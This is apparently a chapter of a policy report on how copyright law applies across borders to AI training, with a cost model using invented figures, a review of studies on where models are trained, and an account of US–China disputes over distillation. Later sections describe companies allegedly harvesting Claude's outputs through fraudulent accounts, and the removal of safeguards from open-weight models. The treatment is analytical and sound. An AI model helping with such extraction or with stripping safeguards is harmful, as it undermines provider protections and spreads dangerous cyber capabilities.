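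The photo agency can't sue in the UK over the copying in Oregon as an infringement of its UK copyright. If the company keeps the weights in the United States, it has probably imported nothing. If it installs them in a British data centre, the agency can try Getty's import argument, but it will lose unless the Court of Appeal disagrees with the High Court or the agency can show that the model has memorised its photographs. No market-access condition applies. The agency's best hope is a claim over outputs, if the chatbot gives British users recognisable copies of its pictures. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Getty* should settle the import argument, but Getty dropped its claim about outputs, so another claimant will have to test that in court. The UK has strict rules on training but very little control over models trained elsewhere.

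In Paris, the newspaper has more options. It can ask the Commission to investigate why the company's copyright policy ignored its opt-out, and the company will reply that European opt-outs have no effect in Oregon. A decision by the EU's courts on a fine under Article 53 would settle that dispute. If the chatbot gets around the newspaper's paywall or retells its articles too closely, the newspaper can sue under the press publishers' right, provided that the Court of Justice follows Szpunar in *Like Company*. If the company stores the model's weights in France, the newspaper can also argue that they contain memorised articles. French judges don't have to follow the Munich court, so the newspaper would want a ruling from the Court of Justice, perhaps after a German appeal court refers the question in one of GEMA's cases.

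The newspaper would gain nothing by bringing a claim like GEMA's over training done in the United States. Even if a French court agreed to hear it, the court would have to apply American law, under which the training in this example is lawful.

Before it sells anything in Shanghai, the company needs a security assessment, filters and labels, and it must be able to explain to the regulator where its training data came from. The Interim Measures require lawful sources but don't specify whether copying that was lawful in Oregon qualifies. Chinese officials could decide this without a court, by refusing to let the service launch. If it does launch and the chatbot draws the cartoon's characters, their owner can sue, as Ultraman's licensee did. The result will depend largely on the company's control over the output and the precautions it took. iQIYI's lawsuit against MiniMax may clarify how Chinese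 judges treat training, but MiniMax is a Chinese company, so a ruling on training in China wouldn't necessarily show how they would treat an American developer.

A photographer has the weakest position in all three cities if her pictures only helped teach the model how light falls on water. The weights contain no copy of her pictures and the outputs don't resemble them, so she has nothing to sue over in London. If she had opted out, the EU's condition of sale might cover her, but only the Commission could enforce it. In Shanghai, she would have to rely on an inspector asking about her pictures.

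## Do copyright rules change where models are trained?

A company that would need licences to train its model in Manchester may not need them in Virginia, and Rättzén thinks developers may exploit this loophole. But moving costs money, and many developers would train in Virginia regardless of copyright law because they already have data centres there.

### Comply, move or leave

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe the choice as a game between governments and companies. A government usually starts by regulating activity within its borders, because that is easiest to police. Companies then comply, leave the market or "evade" the rules through regulatory arbitrage. The government can tolerate this or extend its rules to the activity abroad.

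A US appeals court decided that Microsoft didn't have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which makes American companies hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it.

Evasion is easier for digital services than for goods, since customs officers can seize a car at a port but not a chatbot. Lancieri and colleagues still think evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. According to ProMarket, a company might comply because evasion would cost more or because it fears tougher regulation later.

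Other governments can encourage companies to move. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and other EU countries bore some of the cost. A country could do the same with copyright. If it permits training on books without a licence, it may gain data centres and jobs, while most of the authors who lose licence fees live elsewhere.

A simple inequality captures the company's decision. It trains abroad if

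C > M + p × L

where C is the extra cost of following copyright rules at home, M is the extra cost of training abroad, p is the chance that the home country will extend its rules to models trained abroad, and L is what the company would lose if that happened. If the company can't earn back the cheaper of the two sides, it leaves the market.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | C | M | p × L | Where it trains |
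|---|---|---|---|---|
| British chatbot developer, new law unlikely | £60m | £15m | 20% of £100m = £20m | Abroad (60 > 35) |
| Same developer, new law likely | £60m | £15m | 50% of £100m = £50m | UK (60 < 65) |
| Small firm adapting an existing model | £0.2m | £0.5m | None | UK (0.2 < 0.5) |
| Developer with a cheap data centre in Texas | £60m | −£30m | £20m | Texas (60 > −10) |
| Same Texas developer, no licences needed in the UK | None | −£30m | None | Texas (0 > −30) |

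The British developer changes its mind when the chance of a new law exceeds 45 per cent, so a serious debate in Parliament could affect its decision before any law passes. The developer with the data centre in Texas trains there whether or not British law requires licences. Someone who knew only that it sold chatbots in London and trained them in Texas might easily conclude, wrongly, that it trained there because of copyright law.

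### The UK's impact assessment

The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an impact assessment that Parliament required by law. It compares the four options from the 2024 consultation, but it doesn't recommend one or put a monetary value on their costs and benefits. The government says the evidence is changing too quickly.

The assessment considers each option in two scenarios. In one, developers keep training in permissive countries and pay for little of the material that is free to view online. In the other, lawsuits, foreign legislation or better tools for blocking crawlers make them pay for more of it. A British exception would attract more training in the second scenario, because the UK would then be more permissive than its competitors. The effect of British copyright law therefore depends partly on how American courts rule.

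The UK government isn't aware of any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) trained in a UK data centre. It expects copyright to remain a significant constraint on such training if the law stays as it is. Requiring licences for every model sold in the UK, including those trained abroad, would probably not bring any frontier training to the country either. A broad copyright exception could in theory lead to a British frontier model, but only if other barriers such as energy costs also came down. If copyright owners could opt out of the exception, the result would depend on how many did, and there might still be no frontier training.

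The UK therefore has no frontier training to lose, as far as the government knows, but it could lose engineers. Strict copyright rules can push training abroad without moving the staff, because designing a model in London involves much less copying than training it. The assessment names Google DeepMind as a UK-based company that has produced frontier models while training them in other countries. Frontier development work of this kind contributed about £2 billion to the British economy in 2024.

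The government worries that some of this £2 billion would leave if it required licences for all models on the UK market. The inequality suggests that the amount leaving would be limited. Under such a rule, p is effectively 100 per cent, because a model trained abroad would need the same licences to be sold in the UK. Moving would help only a company willing to give up its British customers. A developer that sells worldwide might be willing, but a start-up that depends on those customers would gain nothing.

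Most of the large figures in the assessment don't measure the effect of copyright. One is a projection that the British AI sector could be worth between £20 billion and £90 billion a year by 2030, up from about £12 billion in 2024. It assumes annual growth of 10 to 40 per cent, based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones. Another is an estimate that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy in 2030.

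The UK's declining share of notable AI models does look worrying. British companies developed about 11 per cent of the world's total in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. The government thinks copyright is probably a barrier, but it also mentions energy costs and the availability of computing power. The timing gives little reason to think copyright is the main cause. The British share was highest in 2010–14, when the UK had no copyright exception for data mining for most of the period, and it fell after Parliament added one for non-commercial research in 2014. But developers in 2012 didn't need to copy much of the internet, so the same law may have become a bigger obstacle as training datasets grew.

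Surveys of companies don't isolate the effect of copyright rules. About one in three British AI start-ups is reportedly considering relocating. More than 25 per cent cite better funding or a larger market, and more than 10 per cent cite regulation, which includes far more than copyright. In another survey, nearly 60 per cent of European and British developers reported delayed launches, but the government says it is unclear whether copyright was the reason. Some of the other research the government cites was done for interested parties, including a survey for Microsoft and a study for a technology trade association.

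The UK government admits it has limited evidence on how copyright affects developers and how licence fees would compare with what they earn in the UK. It especially wants to know more about fine-tuning, the further training of existing models that small British firms often do. A firm that can't easily do this abroad may drop the project. The law would then have changed where AI development happens, even though no company had moved.

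### What licences would cost

The inequality depends heavily on C, the cost of complying at home, and the available figures conflict. The UK government reports that the worldwide market for AI training datasets was worth £2.2 billion, around 1 per cent of global investment in AI in 2024. If that were the full cost of data, few companies would move a training run to avoid it.

But developers currently copy most public web pages without paying, so the figure is a poor guide to what they would pay if they needed permission. HarperCollins reportedly agreed a deal in which Microsoft pays authors $2,500 for each book used in training. At that price, licensing the roughly 480,000 works in the Anthropic settlement would cost $1.2 billion. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites a projection that the most expensive training runs could cost more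 than $1 billion by 2027. Licensing books alone could therefore cost about as much as one of those runs. The price per book would probably fall if a developer licensed so many, but books are only part of the training data.

British copyright law could plausibly be enough by itself to keep frontier training out of the UK, but so could expensive energy or a shortage of computing power. If each of these is enough on its own, changing copyright law would make no visible difference until the government dealt with the others. So if a reform failed to attract training, that wouldn't show that copyright had never mattered.

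### Studies of looser copyright rules

Several researchers have compared countries' copyright rules, and they generally find that countries with broader exceptions do more research or attract more investment. None of their studies measures where companies train AI models, and the best-designed ones cover the topics least related to AI.

*Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) counted 18,441 articles about data mining from 42 large economies between 1993 and 2014. Such articles made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where data mining required the copyright owner's consent, after controlling for income, population, broadband access and the strength of the rule of law.

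Their result on the rule of law is more persuasive than the basic comparison. Among countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law produced less data-mining research. One would expect this if copyright were holding researchers back, because a strict rule should matter more where people expect courts to enforce it. The pattern is harder to explain by rich countries simply doing more research. But the study covered academics, and its data end years before anyone trained a large chatbot. A university that needs a publisher's permission also can't easily move its researchers abroad, whereas a company can rent servers there.

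In *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Peukert compared countries by their AI publications, patents, new companies and contributions to open-source projects. According to his summary for CEPA, countries with permissive copyright rules produced 38 per cent more AI patents and 32 per cent more new AI companies each month than those with restrictive rules, after he controlled for income, population and spending on research and development.

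In his later study for the European Parliament, Peukert reports that research output, patents and new companies grow about 0.5 per cent faster in countries with relevant exceptions. This figure looks much smaller than the earlier one, but it compares growth rates rather than amounts, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. He also warns that a study across countries can't easily separate the effect of copyright from other differences between them.

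His classification of the UK is also a problem. He puts it in the most permissive group, with the United States and Japan. That makes sense for a university, but a company training a commercial model faces a stricter written rule in the UK than in most of the EU, which he puts in the middle group. He seems to have used a map, like the one on the copyright research site Infojustice, that classifies countries by what they allow for non-commercial academic mining. Since the UK has the world's third-largest AI sector, moving it to the restrictive group would probably weaken the correlation. Causation could also run the other way, because a country with many technology companies has more people lobbying for loose copyright rules.

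A better approach is to look at countries before and after they change their law. *R&D Spending and Patenting in the Technology Hardware Sector* (Palmedo, 2017) covers makers of computers, phones, chips and similar products from 2000 to 2014. Seven countries had a fair use rule by 2014, including Singapore, which adopted one in 2006. Palmedo estimated that adopting fair use would raise a company's research spending by 5.25 per cent, or 6.16 per cent when he left out American companies. He allowed for each company's size and income and for fixed differences between countries, so the result doesn't come simply from the United States having both fair use and a large technology industry. The estimated effect on patents was also positive, but only marginally significant.

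The UK's impact assessment cites the 5.25 per cent figure, which supports the general claim that copyright can affect investment. But a phone maker benefits from fair use because customers want devices that store and share music and films, whereas an AI developer wants to copy the works itself. Governments that adopted fair use may also have introduced other policies to help technology companies around the same time.

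Palmedo also summarises research by Josh Lerner on the 2008 American ruling about remote video recorders. In the two and a half years after the ruling, American cloud computing companies received between $728 million and $1.3 billion more venture capital than expected from the trend in Europe. This is the clearest sign that investors respond quickly when a court removes a copyright risk. But the money went to companies based in the United States, and Lerner didn't examine whether anyone moved servers there.

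All these studies count an activity in the country where the company or researcher is based. If a London company trains its model in Iowa, its patents still count for the UK. A country could therefore do well on every measure in Peukert's study even if its companies trained all their large models abroad.

### Chips, power and money

The UK government says most frontier training takes place in countries such as the United States. US law allows fair use, but the country also has 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers by Hwang and Levine's count, so we can't conclude from location alone that copyright rules attracted the training.

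For earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Peukert cites estimates that staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of development costs, hardware for 47 to 65 per cent and energy for 2 to 6 per cent. On those shares, doubling the price of electricity would raise the total by at most 6 per cent, so a high price alone is unlikely to drive a developer out of a country. A shortage of electricity is a different problem, because a data centre can't train models without a grid connection, whatever the price.

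Staff costs also matter less to where a developer trains than it might seem, because engineers can run a training job on servers in another country, as DeepMind's do. Hardware matters more, because a developer will usually want to train where it has already bought or reserved chips. For a company that rents computing power from a cloud provider, M may be close to zero, or even negative if the provider's cheapest data centre is in the United States.

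Access to chips depends on governments too. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the chips used to train large models, and the United States has worked with the EU to restrict China's access to the most advanced ones. China's weak copyright enforcement is therefore of limited use to a foreign developer, which might face few lawsuits for training there but would struggle to get the best hardware.

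Lancieri and colleagues think the main constraint on developers is likely to shift from chips to good data. They wrote after the severe chip shortages of 2022 and 2023, which they expected to ease. If they are right, copyright will matter more when companies decide where to train models, and those that stay in the United States for its hardware could become more willing to leave. Any copyright reform would then have larger effects than past evidence suggests.

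### Japan and Singapore

Japan and Singapore are useful test cases because they changed their laws to make training easier. Japan's 2019 copyright exception excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 exception is the closest model for the broad exception in the UK's assessment. It requires lawful access, but developers don't have to argue fair use.

The law as written makes Japan and Singapore safer for developers than the United States, where Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books and Ross Intelligence lost in the Third Circuit. If copyright were the main influence on where developers train models, frontier training should have shifted towards those two countries. Most of it still takes place in countries such as the United States, so developers seem willing to accept considerable legal risk for American hardware and capital.

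The two exceptions could still have had a smaller effect. The UK government discusses both countries' laws without citing any large training run that either one attracted, but it wasn't trying to survey such runs. Some may have gone there because of the exceptions, and others may have stayed in Japan instead of going to California. Earlier evidence from Singapore is mildly encouraging for supporters of reform. A study that Palmedo describes found that after Singapore adopted fair use in 2006, industries making products for private copying grew faster than a comparison group. Those industries mostly made electronics and storage devices, and AI developers may choose locations for different reasons.

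Singapore also has little land for data centres, and large training runs need a large power supply, which a developer can't move along with its data. Japan is a better test because it has a much bigger economy and its own technology companies. A fair test would still need to compare large training runs in Japan before and after 2019 with those in a similar country that kept its old law. South Korea isn't a suitable comparison because it already had fair use.

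### Companies that moved or stayed away

The clearest case of a company choosing a location because of copyright predates generative AI. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States so that it could rely on fair use. American courts accepted the defence, and Google avoided liability for the scanning in Europe because it had done no copying there. People in Europe could still use the service. Rättzén fears that AI developers will do something similar, but Google was an American company keeping the work at home. The case shows that copyright can influence where a company copies books, but not that it would make a company leave a country.

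In the best-known case of a company withdrawing a product, Google closed Google News in Spain in 2014 after a new copyright law required news aggregators to pay publishers. Visits to Spanish news sites then fell by 8 to 14 per cent, according to research that Peukert cites. The closure is good evidence that a large company will sometimes give up a national market to avoid paying for content. But Google News carried no advertising, so Google had much less to lose than a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions.

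Recent withdrawals of AI products are weaker evidence. In 2024 Meta cancelled the European release of one of its Llama models, blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Apple also held back AI products in Europe. The medical AI company OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK because of regulatory risk, according to an opinion piece from the FII Institute (2026). None of these explanations mentions copyright, and the companies could have been worried about privacy, competition or medical rules.

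The UK government notes that leading developers have not withdrawn their models from the EU in response to its rules on training transparency, which is some evidence against mass withdrawals. Developers could still withdraw if the Commission enforced opt-outs against models trained abroad, since licensing the works costs far more than publishing a summary of the training data.

Most of the remaining examples, such as the warnings from OpenAI and from Hwang and Levine, are predictions by people who want permissive law. They may be right, but a company has good reason to threaten to leave even if it would stay, because the threat has no downside and may frighten a government into loosening the law.

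The evidence reviewed here includes no publicly documented case of a developer moving frontier model training from one country to another because of copyright. Such moves may still have happened. A company facing lawsuits would be unwise to announce that it had moved to avoid them, and a decision to build the next data centre in another country wouldn't look like a move.

### Comparisons that could settle it

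More American examples can't separate the effect of copyright rules from that of computing power. A better comparison would keep the supply of chips and electricity roughly constant while copyright rules varied.

Comparing the EU with the UK is one way to test whether copyright rules affect where models are trained. The EU's general text and data mining exception took effect across member states from 2021, after the UK had left, and the UK did not change its own law. Developers in both places could buy the same chips and faced fairly high energy prices. If copyright has a large effect, commercial training should have grown faster in the EU than in the UK. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because doubts about whether the EU exception covers training may have discouraged developers from relying on it.

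Australia decided in October 2025 not to introduce a text and data mining exception and to consider paid collective licensing instead, according to Akritidou's *Copyright exceptions fall short in the AI age*, published by a trade body for picture agencies. Researchers could also compare large training projects there with those in Japan over the next few years, though they would have to allow for Japan's larger technology industry.

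Comparing different models from the same company might be more revealing. A general chatbot needs huge numbers of books, articles and web pages, while a weather model learns mostly from measurements that raise few copyright problems. Both need chips and electricity. If a company with data centres in several countries trained its chatbots mainly where copyright rules are permissive but spread weather models of similar size more evenly, copyright would be a likely explanation. If it trained both in Texas, cheap power or existing hardware would explain the choice better.

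A broad American ruling against OpenAI would also suddenly change the law without moving any data centres. Researchers could then see whether companies placed new training runs in Japan, bought licences, or appealed and carried on. They would need to track where the runs took place, since company headquarters, patents and investment could stay in California after the training had left.

Developers rarely disclose where they train their models, and Getty couldn't prove where Stability AI had trained its model even in a lawsuit. Governments could require large developers to report the country and approximate size of each training run, confidentially if necessary. Without that information, governments that loosen copyright law to attract AI training may never learn whether the change worked.

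## Training one country's models on another's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends many requests to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the technique in 2015, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley later used text from OpenAI's models to build the chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna.

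AI companies object when competitors train on their models' outputs without permission, because a competitor can get some of the benefit of a very expensive training run for little more than the price of the outputs. If the companies owned the copyright in those outputs, they could at least try suing for infringement. They mostly don't own it, so American companies have asked their government for help against Chinese developers, and the issue has become a dispute between the two countries.

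### Answers that the provider doesn't own

Because US copyright requires a human author, a provider can't claim copyright in what its model writes by itself. The law elsewhere might even favour the distiller. Under the reasoning in *Li v. Liu*, a Chinese court could treat the person who wrote the prompts as the author, although mass-produced prompts would show little of the personal taste that the judges found in Li's picture. The UK government thinks that the author of a computer-generated work under section 9(3) is usually whoever entered the prompt, which here would be the distiller.

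Even if an American provider owned its model's answers, that might not help much against a developer who copies them onto a server in Hangzhou and trains there. The provider would face the same problem as a British photographer whose pictures someone copies in Virginia, because the copying happens outside the owner's home country.

### Contracts, trade secrets and hacking laws

Developers can instead rely on contracts, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic bans commercial access to Claude from China, and says that the Chinese developers it has accused broke both this ban and its terms of service. If an account was opened under a false name, it is hard to prove which company agreed to the terms. People who later download the finished model never agreed to them.

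US judges may also refuse to let companies use contracts as a substitute for copyright. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that scraped its users' posts, partly because X was trying to control the copying of material it didn't own. A distiller could make a similar argument. Even if the provider won, it would still have to collect damages, and Chinese courts have enforced few American judgments. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce, because China and the United States both belong to a treaty on the subject.

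Trade secret law protects a model's weights well, but distillers take only the answers that the provider sells to the public. US law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. The provider would have to show that the answers revealed something it had kept secret, and that using false accounts to get them was improper.

If a court accepted this argument, the claim could cover sales outside the United States. In 2024 a US appeals court let Motorola recover money for a Chinese radio maker's worldwide sales because the company had promoted the radios at American trade shows. But that company had Motorola's stolen source code, so the case against it was much clearer than one based on asking a chatbot questions.

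US hacking law prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to see information doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. That ruling helps an ordinary customer who trains a model on a provider's outputs. A company has a weaker defence if it returns under another name after the provider has banned it. American prosecutors could charge its staff, but China doesn't extradite its own citizens.

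All three kinds of law work better against a reseller or cloud company in the United States than against the developer in China. Providers can also use technical defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Such measures have drawbacks, including lost revenue and disruption for legitimate customers, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

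### If the provider were in Paris or London

Suppose a developer in Shenzhen distils a Paris company's chatbot by training a model on its answers. EU copyright probably doesn't protect those answers. The EU's separate database right is unlikely to help the company, because it protects investment in collecting existing material rather than in creating new material.

The French company's contract may be stronger than an American one. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a price-comparison site that had taken flight data from Ryanair's website. It held that if no intellectual property right protects a database, EU database law doesn't limit the restrictions its owner can impose by contract. The lack of copyright therefore left Ryanair freer to set its terms, although it weakened X's position in California.

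EU trade secret law has the same weakness as American law, since it lets people study a product they lawfully hold. But it also covers "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully acquired secret. Importing or selling such goods is unlawful if the importer or seller knew, or should have known, where the secret came from. The UK has similar rules. These rules are close to the right that Rättzén wants for copyright, because they apply when the product is imported or sold. A court would still have to decide that the answers contained a secret and that a model counts as goods.

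British law on computer misuse applies only if there is some link with the UK, such as a computer there. It would be little help to an American provider whose servers were in Virginia if the distiller was in Shenzhen.

The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit distillation, but it could reveal its use. Under the European Commission's template for the training summary, developers must name any commercially available models that generated their synthetic data. A Chinese developer selling a distilled model in the EU would have to name the source model or risk a fine.

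### What American developers allege

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. In review documents that *Nature* published with their paper that September, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-generated text.

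Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* report that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of operating on a larger scale.

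| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | When the figure was reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million in six weeks | By July 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 151 million from May to July | September 2026 |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three companies accused in February, but it accounts for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges alleged that month.

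Anthropic said in general terms that it identified the companies from technical data about the accounts and, for Moonshot, from matches with the public profiles of senior staff. It also said that other companies had seen some of the same activity. This is more detail than OpenAI gave in 2025, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's conclusion without the underlying records. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports strong action against the Chinese companies, acknowledged in spring 2026 that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies whose models were targeted. It added that the public record didn't show how much any particular Chinese developer depended on distillation.

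The US government has since backed the accusations. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the original three. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' AI strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it.

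### China's reply

China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless. In a September statement, it described distillation as a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, it had said that Chinese and American models often come out at nearly the same time, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). A short gap leaves less time for copying but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic says that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

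Fudan University's article gives an example of copying in the other direction. The American company behind the coding tool Cursor promoted a new model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The omission was embarrassing, but building on Kimi K2.5 wasn't distillation. Moonshot had published the model's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic had tried to keep Chinese companies from using its models.

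The article's argument that distillation can't explain everything is more convincing. A company doesn't learn how to design a more efficient model from Claude's answers, and DeepSeek has published several such designs of its own. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. After a seven-month investigation with the Select Committee on China, it concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

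Anthropic's new defences may help to settle how much distillation matters. If they work as well as the company reports, and distillers can't switch to another American provider, Chinese developers that depend on distillation should fall further behind over the next year. If those developers keep pace, the committee has probably overestimated distillation's importance.

### What Washington has done

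In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (PBS News, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable, but announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats the next day to warn other governments, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

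The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The government would have 180 days to identify companies that extract capabilities from American models, and would publish their names. The Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign companies. The President could also freeze their assets. A House committee approved the bill in April, but it wasn't law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

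Sanctions could reach a Chinese developer without help from a Chinese court, which makes them stronger than a private lawsuit. They could also hurt American businesses. Cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and firms that have built products on Chinese models could be dealing with a blocked company.

By mid-October, according to Zhou, the US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu was already on it for other reasons. The government had done more to restrict its own use of Chinese AI. In October it ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would impose a similar ban on the military. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from the banned ones, including by distillation,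 so an American company that distilled a Chinese model could lose military customers.

The United States imposed sanctions over AI trade secrets on 19 October, but for ordinary theft rather than distillation. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) links the five entities to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material. They include his start-up and an investment firm along with its funds. The sanctions law covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government might try to use it against distillers, but, like a private claimant, it would have difficulty showing that a chatbot's answers are secret.

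### The charge of inconsistency

American developers train on other people's work without permission and call this fair use, but they describe Chinese developers' training on their models' outputs as theft. China's commerce ministry and some Americans consider this a double standard. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, responded to Anthropic's February announcement with "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??"

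The US government has the same problem. The Justice Department's September brief for OpenAI defended training on books as the learning of statistical patterns. A model distilled from Claude also learns patterns, and its answers needn't resemble any answer Claude gave. Yet that month the security agencies called this learning "extraction". The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the Justice Department was discussing only copyright, but its argument makes it hard to defend calling distillation "theft".

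The best reply is that the developers object to deception and direct competition, not to learning from outputs as such. Opening thousands of accounts under false names is dishonest whatever the law says about training. A distilled chatbot also competes with the chatbot it learned from, and the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence largely because Ross had copied a competitor's work to build a substitute. A developer can consistently defend training on novels to build a general assistant while opposing both practices.

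But Anthropic would then have to accept the same arguments from other people. It downloaded pirated books, and many websites' terms forbid automated copying, as Anthropic's forbid distillation. News publishers say that chatbots replace their articles. Some distillers also paid for subscriptions, while AI developers paid nothing to most people whose web pages they used. These arguments justify action against fraudulent accounts, but they also weaken American developers' defence against publishers whose paywalls the developers circumvent or whose readers they take.

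China's position may not last either. Its developers have gained users by giving models away. But the House committee reports that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A Chinese company that charges for its best model will have much the same reason as Anthropic to stop rivals from distilling it.

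### Whether the safeguards are copied too

Anthropic's main public argument is that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons or attack computer systems.

A model trained on a rival's outputs could plausibly lack the rival's safeguards. Some safeguards are refusals the original model has learned, and others are filters on the provider's servers. A developer that wants better coding skills collects answers about coding, which include few refusals, and it never obtains the filters. It has to build its own, and its priorities may differ from the original provider's. Chinese regulators require models to refuse many requests, but political content is one of their chief concerns.

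By October, Anthropic was claiming that distilled models had in practice lacked safeguards to match their abilities. Its example was Zhipu, which it accused of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models. According to the House committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu published its model's weights, and the committee says that anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

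The ability has clearly spread, but distillation only partly explains the missing safeguards. If Zhipu had trained the same model without Claude's answers, users could strip its safeguards just as easily. The same is true of American models with published weights. Distillation probably makes dangerous abilities available sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much Chinese developers rely on it, which is still unresolved. To show that distillation itself weakens safeguards, researchers would need to compare distilled models with models of similar ability that the same developer had trained independently.

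### Distillation in the trade talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, China's commerce ministry had offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI while threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. In October, the ministry protested against the new sanctions and the ban on Chinese AI in civilian agencies. In the same statement, it urged the United States to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue.

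So China has linked the dispute to the talks, at least in public, but the talks have a different focus. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and expected to compare methods of testing models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Distillation could still become a bargaining issue. Just Security favours letting the President choose whether to impose sanctions, because he could then withhold them if the Chinese companies stopped. The administration's restraint so far might reflect a wish to protect the talks. It might equally reflect the view of David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in.

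## Do these disputes obstruct agreement on AI safety?

American and Chinese officials have kept discussing AI safety while they argue about distillation, but the argument could still limit what they agree on. Copyright disputes could also limit agreement between other governments, or between a government and the companies whose models it wants to test. Both kinds of dispute may instead matter little in talks whose outcome depends mainly on military rivalry and computer chips.

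### How a quarrel over data could spread

Governments sometimes refuse to cooperate on one subject until they get their way on another, which negotiators call issue linkage. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed in November, after the two presidents met. In December 2025 the United States likewise suspended a technology agreement with the UK that covered AI, reportedly in part because of Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards. China could suspend AI safety talks if Washington imposed sanctions on a Chinese developer for distillation.

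Distrust can obstruct agreement even when no one makes a threat. If two governments agree to report AI incidents to each other, each has to believe much of what the other side's developers say. American officials who think a Chinese company opened thousands of accounts under false names will probably doubt its incident reports. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Such cooperation seems realistic for an emergency hotline, which is useful even to governments that deeply distrust each other. An agreement to limit training is harder, because a country that cheated could gain a lead before the other found out.

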